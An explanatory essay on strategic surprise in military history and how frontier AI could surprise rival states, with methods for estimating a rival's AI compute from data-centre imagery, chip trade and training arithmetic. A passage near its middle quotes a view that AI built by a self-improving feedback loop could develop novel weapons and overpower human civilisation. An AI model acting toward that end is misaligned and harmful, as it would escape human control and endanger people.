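# Strategic surprise in military AI, and how states share intelligence on rival capabilities to prevent it

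## What strategic surprise is

A state suffers strategic surprise when another actor's unexpected action or capability overturns core assumptions in the state's plans and forces a major response. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 is the best-known case. Other cases include the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973, the al-Qaeda attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Hamas raid out of Gaza on 7 October 2023. Commanders have always tried to foresee such attacks, but doing so as specialised work is fairly recent. Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, dates it to the early Cold War, when Pearl Harbor was a recent memory and new long-range weapons had made an attack without warning more dangerous. Cynthia Grabo was a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 and first wrote the book as a classified textbook for her colleagues.

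Artificial intelligence is a newer worry. Armed forces are buying AI systems, companies are building general-purpose ones that armed forces can adopt, and each government has to judge how advanced its rivals' systems are. Most of the concepts for making that judgment predate the technology and come from the study of surprise attacks.

### Strategic and tactical surprise

"Strategic" refers to how much the victim has to rethink. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) call a surprise strategic only if it surprises someone who shapes overall policy, deeply disrupts at least one domain, and leads to a major response. They admit that the last condition means policymakers partly decide, by how they react, whether a surprise was strategic. By this definition, a government that dismisses a rival's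 new weapon has not suffered a strategic surprise, at least until the weapon harms it.

In a tactical surprise, the victim expects an attack but misjudges its time, place or strength. Grabo's *Strategic Warning* gives the example of the Soviet attack on the Japanese army in Manchuria in August 1945. The Japanese had watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for about seven months, and correctly judged that the Soviet Union would attack and would be ready at any time after 1 August. The attack came around midnight on 8 August, and the army there had no immediate warning. In June 1950, neither American intelligence officials nor American commanders expected North Korea to invade the South. When analysts picked up the last North Korean preparations, they took them for exercises, in large part because they did not expect an invasion. The United States thus suffered both strategic and tactical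 surprise on the same day.

Grabo thinks that almost any competent attacker can achieve tactical surprise. Big troop deployments are hard to hide, but they may be complete weeks before the attack. The last steps (final orders, the issue of ammunition, a night march to the start line) leave few traces. Attack dates also change, and in a study Grabo cites of 162 operations with a set date, about 44% started late and 5% early. Analysts therefore do better to judge early whether an attack is probable than to wait for the final days, when there are often fewer signs. Matthew Slusher argues in CSIS's *The Challenge of Military Surprise in an Open World* that satellite images, drones and social media have since made large preparations even harder to conceal, but he considers surprise far from obsolete.

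### Intention, capability and use

Victims also differ in what they misjudge about an enemy. Before Pearl Harbor, American officials knew about Japan's military build-up and its ambitions in the Pacific but misjudged its intentions, failing to foresee the decision to strike Hawaii. Before the attack of 7 October 2023, Israel largely misjudged Hamas's capabilities. *Michael Handel, October 7, and the Theory of Surprise*, an essay by the political scientist James Wirtz in Military Strategy Magazine, reports that days before the raid Israeli intelligence thought Hamas could breach the Gaza barrier in no more than a few places. Hamas breached it in about thirty places during the attack.

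A familiar technology can still cause surprise when an adversary uses it in an unforeseen way. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan used improvised bombs, a very old weapon, in ways that forced the US military to adopt expensive new countermeasures. The strategist Colin Gray (2005) wrote in *Transformation and Strategic Surprise* that technological surprise is improbable, but that the surprising use of technologies many countries share is almost certain.

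Real cases mix these kinds of surprise. In 1962 American analysts knew what Soviet nuclear missiles could do, but they misjudged Soviet intentions and did not expect Moscow to dare to put the missiles on Cuba. From there, the missiles could reach much of the United States, so the deployment also suddenly increased Soviet capability.

Capability intelligence is information about what another actor's systems can do, as distinct from what that actor intends. Grabo mentions an old military precept that intelligence officers should estimate only an enemy's capabilities, not its intentions. The precept is appealing because analysts can count missiles but not decisions. But at Pearl Harbor and in Cuba, the victim had a fair knowledge of the hardware and was still surprised.

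### Why victims miss what they already know

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, wrote the founding study of the problem, *Pearl Harbor*, in 1962. She called evidence that points to the coming attack a signal and everything else noise, though much of the noise was just as believable at the time. She found that in 1941 the signals were scattered among several American agencies, and nobody at the centre had put them together. Noise suggesting a Japanese move south or into Siberia drowned out some of them. Bureaucracy slowed others, and secrecy rules kept still others from people who could have used them. In his foreword to the book, the economist Thomas Schelling attributed the deeper fault to "a poverty of expectations", by which he meant a fixation on a few familiar dangers at the expense of likely ones.

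Richard Betts's *Surprise Attack* (1982) examines Pearl Harbor, Korea and three Arab-Israeli wars, and concludes that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve their intelligence services' warnings. In an earlier article, which Kitchens quotes in *Crisis and Intelligence*, Betts had argued that the people who collect raw information seldom make the crucial mistakes, analysts make them occasionally, and the decision makers who read the analysis make them most often. Governments can reduce surprise by pooling and sorting what they know if the main problem is scattered information, but more information will help much less if the main problem is disbelief. Wohlstetter didn't separate the two problems very sharply. In a later essay, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes, she wrote that "the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem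 of decision".

All explanations of this type face an objection. INSS (2024), a paper from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, points out that surprise attacks at the start of twentieth-century wars succeeded every time. Bias and groupthink vary from one government to the next, so they can't explain an outcome that never varied. This is a good point, but the record may be unbroken partly because of which cases it includes. An attacker who sees that the defender is alert can call off the attack, leaving historians with an apparent false alarm instead of a failed surprise attack to count.

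Michael Handel, who taught at the US Naval War College, offered a reason why surprise recurs even against well-informed victims. As Wirtz reconstructs the argument in Military Strategy Magazine, the weaker side in a conflict can't win a fair fight, so it is drawn to plans that work only if the opponent is absent. The stronger side assesses such a plan as if its own forces would be alert and in the way, so the plan looks absurd. It therefore does little to prepare, which makes the plan feasible. Handel called this the risk paradox: "The greater the risk, the less likely it seems".

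The Hamas attack of October 2023 fits this description closely. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the attack plan at least a year in advance, and in July 2023 an analyst reported that Hamas was training for parts of it. Officers judged the plan aspirational. The army apparently had no plan for meeting an attack on that scale. Wirtz warns that the full record is years away, so these details may change.

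### The path of a warning

A warning here means a judgment that reaches decision makers early enough for them to act on it. Grabo argues that a warning doesn't exist until someone has conveyed it to a policymaker and the policymaker knows he has been warned. It can therefore fail during collection, analysis, communication or decision. Her best illustration is the Chinese intervention in the Korean War in the autumn of 1950, when American and allied troops were advancing north towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border.

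Intelligence collection mostly worked before China intervened in the Korean War. Reports described a build-up of Chinese forces in Manchuria. On 3 October 1950 Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that their troops would enter Korea if UN forces crossed the 38th parallel, and from about 26 October UN troops were fighting Chinese units and taking prisoners. Collection can still fail because of what people higher up believe. Before the North Korean invasion that June, American agencies had put little effort into watching North Korea, mainly because they didn't think it would attack.

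Analysts misjudged China's intentions, then partly corrected their mistake. They reasoned that China ought to intervene early, while its ally still held territory worth saving, and as the weeks passed they grew more convinced that the moment had gone. In the week before the first contact, the interagency warning committee judged it increasingly likely that China had decided to stay out. The committee had changed its mind by 15 November, about ten days before the main Chinese offensive. Grabo considers its new judgment a substantial warning, though not as loud or clear as it might have been.

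Grabo says that nobody can establish who read the warning or how many believed it. Warnings often fail at this stage because of ordinary office work. Colleagues add caveats while clearing the text, or the alarming sentence is deep in a long report and the reader has time for only one paragraph. Other warnings arrive too late. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) notes that effective action may no longer have been possible when the last messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of 7 December 1941.

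No commander halted the advance or prepared defences. General Douglas MacArthur and his staff thought Chinese intervention possible but irrational, according to War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy. The Chinese struck on 26 November, and the result was close to a military disaster. Grabo counts the episode as a failure of warning because nobody acted on the November judgment, however good it was.

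Ikani grades analysis, communication and political reception separately to find where a warning failed. She counts a warning as successful if leaders received it in time, understood it and considered what to do. By that standard, the American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 succeeded in Washington, although the invasion went ahead. They failed with French and German officials, who heard the same warnings but remained unconvinced. American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons two decades earlier, and the fall of Kabul had surprised Washington months before. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when Russia attacked.

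Leaders who try to avoid surprise by waiting for certainty make the problem worse. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war to argue against planning around unambiguous warning. Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to eliminate surprise. The necessary data will often be missing or corrupted, an adversary's AI may feed the system false signals, and officials can still misread or politicise the output.

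### When technology is the surprise

Some strategic surprises have no attacker. INSS (2025) classes the collapse of the Soviet Union and the fall of the Shah of Iran as "diffuse surprises", and new technologies can also upset a state's plans without anyone intending it. Langan Riekhof and Lin define a strategic technological surprise as a development in technology that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. They sort these surprises by the stage of a technology's life at which they occur.

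| Category | What planners failed to foresee | Example from Langan Riekhof and Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | A breakthrough that overturns accepted science | The discovery of prions in 1982, which challenged the view that infection needs DNA or RNA |
| Timing | When a breakthrough would arrive | The first Soviet atomic bomb, in 1949 |
| Novel use | What people would do with a known device | Hobby drones that drop grenades in Ukraine |
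| Diffusion | How fast or how widely a technology would spread | Facebook's growth from a student network into a global source of news |
| Secondary effects | Consequences that appear years later | The printing press, which in time helped to overturn power structures |
| Compounding effects | What several technologies would do together | The internet once personal computers and smartphones had put it in everyone's hands |

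The framework may be too broad for a defence ministry, which can do little about an invention as far-reaching as the printing press. Emergence, timing, novel use and diffusion are easier to deal with, because a rival working on a technology usually leaves evidence. Langan Riekhof and Lin think scientific papers, patents and commercial activity already give ample early warning of new technologies, and that the hard part is picking out the few that will matter.

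The categories also leave out who develops a capability first, an issue that comes up in their own historical review. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Americans already knew that satellites were possible. They were surprised that a country they had thought backward had built one before they did. In response, the US government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, in 1958 to fund defence research. The United States had known the state of the art, but it was in the position of Handel's stronger party, inclined to dismiss what a weaker one might manage. Langan Riekhof and Lin put the 2025 release of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek R1 in the same class, and they add that a rival's new capability can matter strategically even when the United States already has it.

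Military AI raises this question about two groups of systems. Some are built for armed forces, such as software that steers a drone, picks out targets in imagery or helps a headquarters plan an operation. Others are civilian frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Companies develop them for ordinary customers, but a military can adapt them for intelligence analysis, cyber operations or planning. A government that watches only a rival's arsenals and weapons laboratories will miss these civilian models. Langan Riekhof and Lin expect the military use of civilian technology to bring frequent, smaller surprises that become strategic as they add up.

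## How AI could produce a military surprise

AI could surprise a rival's armed forces in at least five ways. Two begin with a civilian frontier model, and the other three begin with hacking, scientific research, and already known weapons, one each. They differ in speed, and even more in what a state watching for them could find out beforehand.

### A stronger model kept unreleased

A company usually has a new model for some time before selling it, and may decide never to sell it. Meanwhile, its staff or a government it works with can use a system that outsiders have never tested. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the US developer Anthropic, mentions three internal models better than any the public had seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of their successors.) The information comes from METR, a nonprofit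 that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks inside the company in 2026.

Anyone who knew only the public models could also have misjudged the trend. METR found that since October 2025 the test scores of Anthropic's models had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

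METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it might help other developers. A foreign intelligence service with no source inside the company has only the redacted version. American analysts face the same problem with China. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief, a US national security website, that China runs models it hasn't made public, so the gap with the United States may be smaller or larger than it looks.

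Even a rival who obtained the model might underestimate it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, notes that current models can solve many problems only with enough computing power to reason for a long time. The owner of a large data centre can therefore get results that a foreign laboratory testing the same model on modest hardware will not see. The rival could observe buildings, power lines and chip purchases beforehand, but the capability would arrive as soon as training finished.

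### A civilian model moved into military use

Here the rival knows about the model but misjudges how soon an army will use it, or for what. Langan Riekhof and Lin would call this a surprise of timing or novel use. A headquarters can adopt a model fairly quickly, because the model already exists and the army mainly needs a contract and a secure network. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified US networks, according to The Cipher Brief, and signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Access can also end quickly. The arrangement broke down when Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

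China has tried to make the same transfer routine. USCC's *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, described rapid progress in military AI through "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of using commercial technology for defence. In February 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. According to an analysis cited by The Cipher Brief, the Chinese developer DeepSeek is helping to modernise the military's healthcare system. This work is far from weapons development, but it involves a frontier developer working with military data and customers.

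A watching state could learn a fair amount from the model itself, and perhaps from procurement notices and company announcements. It would have much more trouble learning how well the army had connected the model to its data and command systems. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data. Comparing the two sides' models would not reveal either advantage.

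AI is reaching the front line more slowly. OpenAI's Pentagon contract gives access only through the cloud, so the military can't build the models into weapons or field sensors, and an enemy will try to cut the connection. In March 2026, the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works without a connection. The project was still at an early stage when The Cipher Brief described it.

### A jump in cyber capability

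Progress in AI is uneven, and Pruet and colleagues use the term "spiky AI" for systems with extraordinary ability in a narrow area. Their example is cybersecurity. If a model found software flaws faster than defenders could repair them, its owner could use each flaw the day the model found it to break into any system running the software.

Cyber operations are a likely area for a sudden jump in AI capability because a computer can check whether an attack on a test system worked. Developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score, and it works best where success is easy to measure. A rival would see very little beforehand because there is no production line or test range for a satellite to photograph. The first sign might be an attack, and perhaps an ambiguous one. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic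 warfare*, warns that complex military AI systems will have accidents, which will be hard to tell apart from foreign interference.

A breakthrough in code-breaking would be worse. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method by which a large enough quantum computer, if one could be built, would break much of the encryption then in use. Governments had plenty of notice. The US standards institute announced a competition for replacement codes about twenty years later, in 2015, and organisations still need years to install them. Pruet and colleagues worry that AI's growing ability in mathematics could produce a comparable method without such notice, because whoever found it would have good reason to keep it secret. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ did this after inventing public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.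 It had hidden the invention for years by the time others described it openly.

### Research that undermines an older defence

Missile submarines deter a nuclear attack because an enemy can't find them all. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class boats for this purpose and expects to use them for decades. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, starting in 2030, AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold.

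If AI multiplies the rate of scientific progress by *k* from 2030, then science in year *t* will have reached the level otherwise expected in the year 2030 + *k*(*t* − 2030). With *k* = 10, science in 2040 would be at the level that planners would have expected in 2130. Pruet and colleagues put this fifty years after the planned retirement of the last Columbia-class submarine, which implies that it retires in about 2080, and they estimate that it would not yet have made its first deployment in 2040.

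The factor of ten is an assumption, but the result is not very sensitive to it. If progress is *k* times faster, the science reaches its 2080 level in the year 2030 + 50/*k*. That is 2035 if progress is ten times faster and 2055 if it is only twice as fast, still about 25 years before the last boat retires. A bigger weakness is treating "a century of progress" as a fixed amount of work that AI can speed up. Sea trials take time however capable the researcher is, and the ocean may not carry a usable signal over the distances required.

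The science of detecting submarines with AI is real but immature. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and navies have long used this to hunt for submarines at short range. Researchers are using AI to separate the faint signal from noise and to combine it with other kinds of evidence. Superconducting sensors (made from materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough) are extremely sensitive to such disturbances, but they are awkward to use at sea because they need cooling. AI has shown some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make large networks of these sensors more practical. As of February 2026, Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

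Experts also disagree about whether AI speeds up science at all. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They contrast this with the view of the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who suggest that AI could slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories, which would lead researchers to keep those theories longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but nobody has a sound way to project the speedup.

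A rival might see nothing of the discovery. Weapons science used to need many people and a great deal of money over many years, all of which left traces, whereas an AI system could do much of the theoretical work inside a data centre. To detect submarines across an ocean, a state would still have to manufacture sensors, test them at sea and deploy them, and a rival could notice this. The rival would therefore probably lose decades of warning from the research stage and keep perhaps a few years from the building stage, which is less time than it takes to change a submarine programme. The intention, at least, would not surprise American officials, since the US commission was already reporting in 2023 that China was investing heavily in anti-submarine warfare.

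### New tactics from known systems

An army can also surprise its enemy by finding a new use for equipment that both sides own. Colin Gray thought this far more likely than a surprise from the technology itself, and AI could make it even more likely by helping planners find such uses.

Pruet and colleagues describe one way AI could produce a military surprise. They define the planning horizon of a human or machine as the number of successive decisions whose consequences it can reliably foresee. Some situations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive unless the planner looks far enough ahead. Suppose a commander can look six moves ahead, but rerouting supplies through a certain port turns out badly at the eighth. An enemy whose AI looks ten moves ahead can encourage the commander to use that port. Even if the enemy's horizon lengthened gradually, its options increase suddenly once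 it can see past the depth at which such traps usually lie.

This is theory, and war is much noisier than a board game. Drone warfare in Ukraine is a more modest example that is already happening. Perez says AI now helps forces there adapt in real time. New tactics can spread as fast as new software. Before an attack, a rival could count every drone and truck and still know nothing about the plan. Exercises might reveal some of it, though Hamas's training for parts of its October 2023 attack did little to help Israel prepare.

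### How fast capabilities are growing

METR publishes the best-known measure of the pace of AI progress. It gives AI agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long human experts take to do them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take experts two hours, not to how long the model works.

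*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gave METR's latest result on 20 November 2026, found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

This is awkward for intelligence agencies, whose major reports take months to research, draft and clear. At METR's rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in *m* months, or about 1.8 in three months, 3.2 in six and 10 in a year. An estimate that reaches its first reader six months after its last evidence therefore describes models with less than a third of the current horizon. The US intelligence community published its annual threat assessment on 18 March 2026. At the same rate, the horizon had grown about fivefold by early December.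 Statements about what AI can't yet do are the part of such a document that goes out of date fastest.

Analysts probably shouldn't take METR's headline figure of 3.6 months as the pace of military AI, because it covers tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, analyzes several measures and finds that progress clearly sped up when models that reason at length appeared in 2024, but it cautions that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

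Estimates from work inside companies are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. By this estimate, the agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of around three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours, though the tasks are too different for a precise comparison. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data of this kind to argue that the popular forecasts are far too high and that the gap is widening.

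I find no contradiction here that an analyst would need to settle before writing.

Even on the company's figures, success at the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, which is fast by the standards of government estimates. METR's rate is a reasonable guide for military work that a computer can check, such as finding software flaws, but it is probably too fast for planning a campaign or reading an opponent's intentions. An estimate will stay useful longer if it includes the date of its evidence and a rate of change for each kind of task.

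### Why states hide some capabilities and show others

Public evidence of a weapon also depends on what its owner wants rivals to see. A state that shows a new weapon too early lets its rival copy it or design a countermeasure, but a state that waits too long loses the chance to deter anyone with it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod thought that a state should generally save a secret capability for war, when it is most useful. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argued that disclosure makes more sense when a capability is less unusual and harder to counter.

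A crisis changes a state's reasons for keeping a weapon secret. In December 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu of when a state should disclose a secret weapon during a crisis. They built a mathematical model of bargaining between an aggressor and a defender, each unsure how strong the other is. War harms both sides, so a state that learns its rival is stronger than it thought has a reason to back down. In the model, disclosure is rational in three situations.

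A much stronger state may reveal a new weapon to a rival that underestimates it, instead of making a more dangerous show of force. This works only if the rival's intelligence service notices and draws the right conclusion. When the two sides are about equal, but one is gambling because its leaders think they are losing anyway, the defender may reveal something new to make the gamble look worse and buy time for talks. A state may also reveal a weapon to make up for a poor performance in another war. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off more new weapons than the United States for this reason, after its army's difficulties in Ukraine.

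The model shows when disclosure would make sense for a rational government, but much less about what governments actually do. Jensen and colleagues chose a model partly because states conceal and exaggerate so much that the historical record is incomplete. Their main illustrations are hypothetical crises over Taiwan and in the South China Sea. They also acknowledge that bureaucracies find it hard to patiently keep a secret.

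States have reason to hide the AI capabilities that could cause the worst surprises, because rivals who knew about them could counter them. A software flaw loses most of its value once the defender knows about it and repairs it. A navy that learned its submarines were detectable could change their patrols or add decoys. A huge stock of drones or computing power is harder to counter, so its owner can display it openly. Rivals therefore see a biased sample of a state's capabilities.

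States also find it difficult to demonstrate their AI capabilities convincingly. A rival can track a missile test by radar, but it can measure little when a government announces an AI planning system. Kunertova recommends that NATO use this difficulty to "deter by ambiguity", letting adversaries see that its forces are resilient while keeping its sensitive AI systems opaque to them. Companies, however, reveal a great deal about their AI by selling it, on a timetable that suits their customers and investors.

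### Could a short lead be decisive?

One country could gain a decisive lead if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader's advantage would then grow by itself. Suppose one country is six months ahead and moves at twice the old pace, as METR estimates Anthropic now does, while its rival stays at the old pace. After a year, the lead will have grown to eighteen months of progress at the old pace. Pruet and colleagues add that frontier models have tended to improve in many skills at once, so the first country to cross one important threshold may be the first to cross several.

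Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who expects AI systems produced by such a feedback loop to develop novel weapons very quickly and overpower human civilisation in a conflict. The article also quotes a sceptic who says METR's public report "is missing too much".

The evidence for the first part of this argument is fairly good. METR saw internal test scores and interviewed staff, and its best guess, according to 80,000 Hours, is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR says the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The second part, that a lead on tests would win a war, is supported almost entirely by argument.

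The arithmetic also holds only if the rival stays at the old pace, and it may not. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of a game in which players run governments and AI companies. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, and they very often stole each other's models or research secrets. When one side fell behind, it often used military force to stop the leader from using what it had built. These findings are three facilitators' recollections of a game whose designers had already decided how AI progress works, so they are useful mainly as a list of things a leader might overlook.

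The most common objection is that militaries adopt AI slowly. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on a military depends mostly on how well the military assimilates it, because "if your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat". The Cipher Brief says adoption takes years and concludes that a lead of a few months is practically meaningless, but cites no study for this. Estes explains the delay more concretely, writing that an army needs clean data, secure computers, clear lines of authority and connections to old equipment, and that most projects get stuck along the way. Factories were also slow to adapt to electricity, which they at first used only as a substitute for their central source of mechanical power.

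The objection that militaries adopt AI slowly is strong where thousands of soldiers have to change how they work. It is much weaker for cyber operations, where a small team with a good model could act without retraining anyone. A rival's slow adoption also would not protect a state from a scientific discovery that the rival needed only a few specialists to exploit.

Countermeasures are a separate obstacle. AI depends on data, sensors, communications and electricity, and Kunertova lists ways to attack each of them, from jamming and false signals to physical damage. Electronic warfare in Ukraine is evidence that such methods work against modern forces. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not make a disarming nuclear first strike reliable.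 The attacker could never test the whole operation in advance, and the defender could use decoys, unpredictable movements, computers cut off from networks and other means of delivery. In the submarine example, an attacker that found the boats would still have to destroy nearly all of them, along with any other nuclear forces, on the first attempt. Fearon's argument is persuasive about nuclear war, but it does not rule out a serious defeat in a conventional one.

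Kunertova goes further and concludes that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability and does not produce "shock and awe" by itself. Her evidence is a review of published documents, expert interviews, scenarios and a workshop in Washington. When the participants considered a hypothetical attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones, they preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare. They cared much more about the target, the damage and the casualties than about whether AI had guided the drones. The workshop is useful evidence of how experts expect governments to react, but no workshop can show how a force would cope with a capability the participants had not imagined. Kunertova's claim about vulnerability also concerns the weaknesses of forces that adopt AI, and she accepts that familiar attacks will do more harm once those forces depend on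 it. A familiar kind of attack can still cause a strategic surprise if it comes years earlier than anyone had planned for.

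## How states estimate a rival's AI capability

Analysts estimate a rival's AI capability from its chips and electricity, the models its companies release, its army's purchases and patents, and information from spies and intercepted messages. Western researchers have published a lot of this kind of work on China, much of it from nonprofits and companies that use commercial satellite images and downloaded models. Intelligence agencies can use these sources too.

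### Chips, power and data centres

Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings big enough for a satellite to photograph. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capacity of one such site near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, where the Chinese company Huawei owns the chips.

The analysts first looked at how much cooling equipment each building had, because AI chips give off a lot of heat, and excluded one zone where the cooling didn't suggest AI work. They then judged whether a building was running by looking for smears of colour on its cooling fans, which appear in satellite images when the blades are moving. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers, but no water vapour was visible above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so the analysts didn't count it as fully operating. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked out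 front.

Epoch AI estimated from the cooling equipment that the site's computers could draw about 170 megawatts (MW) by August 2026. It then used company disclosures and data on chip supply to convert this into about 81,000 "H100-equivalents". Analysts use the H100, a chip made by the US company Nvidia, as a common unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts other chips to this unit by dividing their peak speed by the H100's. The estimate of chips is less certain than the estimate of power because satellite images don't show what is inside the racks. For a building still under construction, the analysts multiplied a reported capacity of 100,000 chips by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the area.

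Outsiders can't easily check estimates of data center growth based on satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its model to clients and keeps it private.

Trade records help states estimate a rival's total computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Smuggling is the main uncertainty. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents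 were smuggled into China by all routes through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Even if the figure for the other two thirds is right, uncertainty about smuggling means that China's total could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.9 million.

Analysts can estimate how many chips China makes domestically by finding what limits production. Huawei's chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China, so Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even a large error in the memory estimate would leave Huawei far behind. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, nobody could fill a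 one-gigawatt site from existing stock, so a firm order of that size would also be evidence of how much Huawei's factories can produce.

None of this evidence shows who is using the computing power. A data centre that trains a military model looks the same from above as one that answers shoppers' questions, and ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without rules that make suppliers identify their customers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes how Chinese companies have also rented chips in other Asian countries, which an analyst who counts only the chips in China will miss. The rented chips apparently mattered, since Zhipu, a leading Beijing developer also called Z.ai, reportedly delayed releases after Washington tightened the rules on renting.

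### From a building to a training run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. To estimate it for a site, an analyst divides the site's power by the power each chip needs, then multiplies by each chip's speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice (utilisation) and the length of the training run in seconds.

A 100 MW site can hold about 71,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the supporting equipment. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100 at a precision common in training, and the company runs them at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the total is 71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table varies the two least certain assumptions.

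| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 2 kW | 1.4 kW | 1.2 kW |
| Chips at 100 MW | 50,000 | 71,000 | 83,000 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Training compute over 90 days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Power per chip at real sites spans about this range. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts the site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW, or about 1.2 kW each. The Horinger figures work out at about 2.1 kW, slightly beyond the low case, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. An analyst who applied the central assumption of 1.4 kW to Horinger would estimate about 121,000 H100-equivalents, 50% more than Epoch does. The length of the training run is also a guess. If a company trained for 180 days, every figure in the bottom row would double.

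Even an exact figure for training compute wouldn't determine what a model can do. In Epoch AI's data, the American model Grok 3 used an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly ninety times as much as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴. Yet the two models, released within a month of each other in early 2025, scored almost the same on Epoch's index of general capability, at 138.7 and 139.3 respectively. R1's developers had trained it to reason at length before answering, which probably made up for much of the difference. A site's capacity is also an uncertain guide to training compute, because a company can use most of that capacity for experiments or serving customers, or split one training run between several sites.

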